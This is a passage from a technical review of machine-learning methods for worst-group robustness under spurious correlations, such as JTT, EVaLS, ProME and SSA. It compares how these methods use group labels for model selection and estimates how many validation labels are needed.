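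| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

JTT tuned for average accuracy has lower worst-group accuracy than ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy, even though ERM doesn't detect biased samples. ERM reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when tuned for worst-group accuracy.

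Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights. Both changes tend to empty JTT's error set. Upweighting also lowers average accuracy, so tuning for it tends to select settings under which JTT hardly differs from ERM, such as an upweighting factor close to 1.

### Where published methods use group labels

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) sorts methods by the stage at which they use group labels. The table extends this classification to other methods. SELF, from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, refits the last layer on the samples where the predictions of a fully trained model and an earlier copy of it differ most.

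| Method | Group labels on training data | Use of group labels on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every sample | Choosing settings |
| DFR | None | Refitting the last layer and choosing its penalty |
| JTT | None | Choosing the stopping epoch, upweighting factor, learning rate and penalty |
| EIIL with group DRO, AFR, SELF | None | Choosing settings |
| SPARE | None | Choosing the epoch for clustering |
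| GIC | None | Choosing the number of training epochs |
| POTER | None | Building the reference set, choosing the sharpness and maximum size of the weights |
| XRM, TAB, NCT | None | None |

The methods in the last row use other criteria. XRM counts label flips, TAB uses average validation accuracy, and NCT uses the lowest accuracy among the groups in its own tree.

A method that needs group labels in training can be tested with inferred groups instead. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* computes a penalty from the average features of each group, so it normally needs a group label for every training sample. In one experiment on Colored MNIST, it used groups inferred by EIIL and reached an average test accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO on the same groups. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points, so the two methods may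 be equally good. EIIL's groups matched the true ones on over 95% of the samples, so this is an easy case for any method that relies on inferred groups.

When a paper claims that its method needs no group labels, the metric the researchers used to choose the final model is worth checking. If they used worst-group validation accuracy, the result shows what the method can do for someone who already knows the spurious attribute.

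### Choosing by class accuracy

The simplest substitutes need only class labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing models by *worst-class accuracy*, the model's accuracy on its worst class, works well even without group information. BAM stops training when the *class difference*, the absolute difference in accuracy between two classes averaged over all pairs of classes, is smallest.

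Both criteria work if the worst group lowers the accuracy of its class. On CelebA, combining Liu and colleagues' group accuracies for ERM with the validation group sizes gives an accuracy of 86.6% for blond people and 97.2% for everyone else. Blond men are only 6% of the blond class, so classifying all of them correctly would narrow this gap by just three points. The criteria can still help on CelebA because ERM predicts "not blond" too often for both men and women, so a setting that corrects this for women will probably also help men.

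The next table applies the criteria to three Waterbirds models, using the group accuracies Kumar reports for ERM, retraining on images flagged by blurring, and retraining on true groups. Each criterion appears twice, once for a validation set with the same mix of groups as the training set and once for the standard validation set, which is evenly split.

| Criterion | Validation mix | ERM | Blur | True groups |
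|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | either | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Average accuracy | as in training | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Average accuracy | even | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Worst-class accuracy | as in training | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Worst-class accuracy | even | 75.5% | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Class difference (lower is better) | as in training | 6.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Class difference (lower is better) | even | 13.3 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

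With the training mix, average accuracy ranks the three models in reverse order. Worst-class accuracy ranks ERM slightly ahead of the best model. The class difference correctly ranks ERM last but puts the second-best model ahead of the best. With the even mix, average accuracy is enough to find the best model.

This probably explains two results that seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues' JTT fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds when they tuned it for average accuracy. One version of Jo and colleagues' POTER was also tuned for average validation accuracy, but it reached 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the standard version. Liu and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for ERM, which is plausible only if they weighted the groups by their training proportions, so they probably tuned on that weighted average too. Jo and colleagues used the ordinary mean over an evenly split validation set.

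That version of POTER used no group labels and took the whole class-labeled validation set as its reference set. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that it probably benefited from the balance of the Waterbirds validation set, where half of the waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in training. Comparing the two sets therefore shows which images are underrepresented in training. On CelebA, men make up 6.0% of blond people in validation and 5.7% in training, so the same comparison would reveal almost nothing about blond men.

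A class-labeled validation set can therefore replace group labels when its mix of groups resembles the test set's and differs from the training set's. Building such a set by balancing the backgrounds requires group labels, even if the method doesn't take them as input. Data from a second hospital or a later year can provide a different mix without group labels.

Class accuracy can also fail completely when the classes are symmetric. Suppose two classes are the same size, and color matches the label for 95% of the samples in each, in both training and validation. A model that uses only color gets 95% of each class right, while a model that uses shape and is 90% accurate on every group gets 90% of each class right. Choosing by worst-class accuracy therefore selects the color model, even though its worst-group accuracy is zero. The difference in accuracy between the classes is zero for both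 models, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### EVaLS: validate on inferred environments

Ghaznavi and colleagues replace the missing validation groups with inferred environments. Their method, EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), starts from a network already trained by ERM:

1. Freeze everything except the last layer, and divide the validation set at random into a retraining part and a selection part.
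2. In each class of the retraining part, take the $k$ samples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest. Refit the last layer on them.
3. Use EIIL to divide the selection part into two environments, then divide each environment by class. With two classes, this gives four environments.
4. Repeat step 2 with other values of $k$ and other settings. Keep the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

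The high-loss samples should be mostly bias-conflicting and the low-loss ones mostly bias-aligned. Ghaznavi and colleagues analyze when taking the two ends of the loss distribution can balance the groups. They assume that the network's output follows a normal distribution in each group of a class, with mean $\mu_{\min}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\min}$ for the minority and $\mu_{\text{maj}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{maj}}$ for the majority. If the minority's outputs vary more than the majority's, some pair of cutoffs always balances the groups. If they vary less, a necessary condition on the minority's share $\varepsilon$ is

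$$\varepsilon \ge \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\min})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2)} - \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\min}}\right).$$

For a minority of 5%, with standard deviations of 1 for the minority and 1.2 for the majority, the means must be at least 1.56 apart. The result shows only that suitable cutoffs exist, and the two ends may have to differ in size. EVaLS takes the same number of samples from each end, so the selected samples may not be balanced, and the choice of $k$ depends on how good the inferred environments are.

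To test those environments, Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran EVaLS-GL, which is the same method with true group labels for selection. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS-GL | For selection | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| SELF | For selection | 91.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
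| DFR | For retraining and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |

EVaLS and EVaLS-GL differ by at most 1.4 points, so on these datasets the inferred environments were about as useful for selection as true labels. EVaLS closes 88% of the gap on Waterbirds and 91% on CelebA, measured against the group DRO results in the same paper. CelebA is better evidence because both parts of the Waterbirds validation set already have evenly split backgrounds. EVaLS also had a standard deviation of 3.1 points on Waterbirds, ten times that of EVaLS-GL.

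EVaLS does not work on every dataset. Ghaznavi and colleagues define the *group shift* of a class as the difference in the minority group's share between its two environments. The shift averages 28.7 points on the datasets with spurious correlations, but only 0.8 for the rarer class of CivilComments and between 1 and 2 for two of the three MultiNLI classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat these two datasets as out of scope because environments with nearly the same mix of groups can't be used to tell which model handles the minority better.

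Calculating the group shift requires group labels, so a practitioner without them cannot tell whether a new dataset is out of scope. Labeling about 50 samples from each environment of a class would usually distinguish a shift of 29 points from one near zero, but only if somebody already suspects which attribute is spurious. EVaLS also inherits EIIL's assumption that the trained model has learned the spurious attribute. If the model relies on the core feature instead, the worst environment will contain samples whose core features are difficult, and selecting a model by its performance on that environment could favor the wrong one.

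### When group labels describe the wrong attribute

Group labels can make selection worse if the data have another spurious attribute that nobody has labeled. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset to test this. The upper half of each image is a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determines the label. The lower half is a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, in red or green. The type of the lower image matches the label 75% of the time, and the researchers varied how often its color matches.

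DFR had group labels for the type of image but not for the color. When color matched the label 95% of the time, DFR's worst-group accuracy was about 35 points lower than with labels for both attributes. EVaLS-GL, which used the incomplete labels only for selection, did better than DFR, and EVaLS, which used no group labels, did best. A group-labeled validation set measures robustness only to the labeled attribute, so a model that ignores the type of image but relies on color can look robust. The UrbanCars results in the table above show a milder version of this problem, with DFR trailing EVaLS when it had labels for one of the two attributes.

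### Rank the models after retraining

The order of the steps matters when the last layer will be refitted. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved during training, and the usual practice is to choose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy and then refit its last layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, argue that this can discard the best features. Let $\theta_t$ be the feature layers of checkpoint $t$, $f_t$ its original last layer and $\hat h_t$ a new last layer fitted to balanced groups. The two selection rules are

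$$t_{\text{pre}} = \arg\max_t \mathrm{WGA}_{\text{val}}(f_t \circ \theta_t), \qquad t^\star = \arg\max_t \mathrm{WGA}_{\text{val}}(\hat h_t \circ \theta_t),$$

where $\mathrm{WGA}_{\text{val}}$ is worst-group validation accuracy. The first rule judges a last layer that nobody will use. That can mislead, because a network such as Kirichenko and colleagues' on Waterbirds can have much better features than its accuracy before refitting suggests.

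ProME applies the second rule. During training, it measures how much more similar each sample is to the average features of its own class than to those of the nearest other class. It splits the samples at the median difference into two environments and trains with an invariance penalty across them. It then freezes each saved checkpoint, fits a new last layer on group-labeled validation data, and keeps the checkpoint and last layer with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Refitting the last layer takes little compute, even for many checkpoints.

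Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. They took the earlier results from publications with different protocols, so part of the gain may come from differences in training. The gain also reflects the whole method, including the new environments, and not just the selection rule. The rule should be useful with any method that refits the last layer, including those without group labels, where the second rule could use the worst inferred environment. Anyone applying it should fit the last layer on one set of samples and rank the results on another, because a flexible last layer can fit a small validation set almost perfectly.

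### How JTT does with a smaller validation set

A team that can afford some group labels needs to know how few are enough. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on random subsets of the validation set. The group counts below are expected values for a random subset, calculated from the full validation sets.

| Part used | Waterbirds: images (waterbirds on land) | Worst-group accuracy | CelebA: images (blond men) | Worst-group accuracy |
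|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 (133) | 86.7% | 19,867 (182) | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 240 (27) | 84.0% | 3,973 (36) | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 120 (13) | 86.9% | 1,987 (18) | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 60 (7) | 76.0% | 993 (9) | 82.2% |

Accuracy drops clearly only on Waterbirds at 1/20. The caption in the paper places this drop on CelebA, but the paper's numbers show it on Waterbirds. With seven waterbirds on land, each one changes the measured accuracy by 14 points, so a poor setting can easily be chosen by luck. CelebA had only about nine blond men at 1/20, but its accuracy did not drop. The same settings may have been chosen each time, since three of the four results are identical.

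The Waterbirds result understates how many labels are usually needed. The 120 images contain 13 waterbirds on land only because the validation set has evenly split backgrounds. With the training mix, 120 images would contain one or two, and getting 13 would take about 1,140 labels. CelebA's validation set has nearly the same mix as its training set, so its figure of roughly 1,000 labels is a better guide for an ordinary dataset.

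### Methods designed for a few labels

Validation labels can also serve as training data. In 2022, Nam, Kim and colleagues introduced SSA (spread spurious attribute), which trains a model on the group-labeled samples to predict the spurious attribute, applies it to the rest of the training data and runs group DRO on the resulting groups. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, SSA's worst-group accuracy is 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 69.9% on CivilComments, close to the 90.6%, 89.3% and 69.0% of group DRO with true labels. Its advantage over methods based on a model's mistakes is that it learns the attribute from human labels, so it still works when the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one.

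Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, combine the attribute predictor, the classifier and the tuning in one procedure, called Bi-PG-DRO. The predictor gives each unlabeled sample $i$ a probability $\gamma_{ig}$ of belonging to group $g$. With $\ell_i$ as the sample's loss, the estimated loss of the group is

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ig} + \epsilon},$$

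where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The procedure then has two levels:

- The lower level fits the last layer by group DRO on these estimated losses. A number $\eta$ limits how far the group weights may move away from equal weights.
- The upper level adjusts the attribute predictor, the feature layers and $\eta$ to reduce the worst-group loss on the group-labeled validation samples. It also keeps the predicted group sizes close to an estimate of the true ones.

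The predictor therefore doesn't have to identify groups accurately, as long as the groups it predicts lead to a robust classifier. The labeled samples also train the feature layers, so they can't provide an independent test of the finished model.

Shen and colleagues gave their method and the baselines group labels for 5% of the validation data on Colored MNIST, 15% on CelebA and 3% on CivilComments. For the standard validation sets, this would mean about 500, 3,000 and 1,400 labels. These are the worst-group accuracies:

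| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| XRM | 68.8% | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| SSA | 70.0% | 58.6% | 27.4% |
| Bi-PG-DRO, simplest version with fixed $\eta$ | 67.8% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Bi-PG-DRO | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

These figures are not comparable with standard results, because Shen and colleagues also changed the smallest groups between training and testing. On CelebA, for example, none of the blond men in the training and validation data wear glasses, but all of those in the test data do. The gains on CelebA and CivilComments are large, but they may come more from handling this added change well than from using few labels well. On Colored MNIST, the full method's lead over SSA is within the variation between runs. The simplest version trails both XRM and SSA on that dataset, although Shen and colleagues say it beats every baseline.

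POTER can work with an even smaller reference set. Jo and colleagues normally use all 599 bias-conflicting images in the Waterbirds validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with a quarter of them and 89.8% with about 60. They changed nothing else in the experiment, which implies that they still chose the settings on the full validation set and needed group labels for all 1,199 of its images. Finding 60 bias-conflicting images also takes labels. In data with the Waterbirds training mix, where 5% of images are bias-conflicting, a random search would take about 1,200.

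The reference set's class labels can contain some errors. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of them, worst-group accuracy fell to 87.9%, and at 30% it was 82.5%. A cheaper, less careful annotator may therefore be acceptable for this set.

### Working out a budget

Suppose you want 30 samples from a group that makes up 1.2% of the data, like the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. If you label samples at random, you will need 30/0.012 = 2,500 labels on average. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 30, you will need about 3,300.

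A practitioner can reduce this by choosing which samples to label. The table gives the average number of labels needed to find 30 samples from the worst group, based on the contents of JTT's published error sets.

| Samples to label | Waterbirds on land | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from all the data | 2,500 | 3,520 |
| Random samples from the group's class | 596 | 525 |
| Random flagged samples | 157 | 319 |
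| Random flagged samples from the group's class | 113 | 273 |

Much of the reduction in labeling comes from using the class labels, which are already available. An annotator looking for waterbirds on land can skip landbirds, which cuts the work by about three quarters. Compared with a random search within the class, detection reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of five on Waterbirds but only two on CelebA, where the error set contains many blond women. On MultiNLI, where only 2.2% of flagged pairs are in the worst group, finding 30 neutral pairs with negation would take about 1,360 labels when searching the flagged pairs and 3,000 when searching all the data.

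The savings depend on knowing which group to look for. If every bias-conflicting group matters, the annotator has to repeat the search in each class. The figures also come from training images, so to build a validation set, the practitioner should run the detector on held-out samples and measure its precision again on the first hundred labels.

Flagged samples are not representative of their group, so validation accuracy measured only on them can be wrong. JTT flagged only 37% of the landbirds on water. If a new model classified 75% of those and 95% of the unflagged ones correctly, its accuracy on the whole group would be 88%, but its accuracy on the flagged images would be 75%. Labeling a random selection of unflagged samples as well, and weighting every labeled sample by the inverse of its probability of selection, corrects for this. It can take many labels when the detector has already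 flagged most of a group. Only 7 of the 928 unflagged waterbirds are on land, so finding each one takes about 133 labels. Those 7 are only an eighth of the group, so leaving them out is reasonable.

Thirty samples from a group are enough to reject a bad setting but too few to compare good ones. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 6.5 points. That is small compared with the 24 points JTT lost on Waterbirds through bad tuning, but larger than most differences between the methods in this section. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 140 samples from the group. Shen and colleagues' theoretical bound on worst-group loss supports the same conclusion, because its validation terms shrink only as the square root of the smallest group's size grows, however many labels the other groups have.

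Trying many settings makes a small sample even less reliable. If 20 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 94% on 30 samples. Similar models make overlapping errors, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but it is still a reason to compare only a few settings and keep some labeled samples for a final test.

If the attribute is known, a sensible first purchase is 100 to 300 group labels on flagged samples from the classes at risk, plus labels on a smaller random selection of unflagged samples. If the best few settings differ by less than the standard error, more labels from the same group will help only if a difference of that size matters in deployment. If the attribute is unknown, the money is better spent on having people inspect flagged samples and on class-labeled data from another source.
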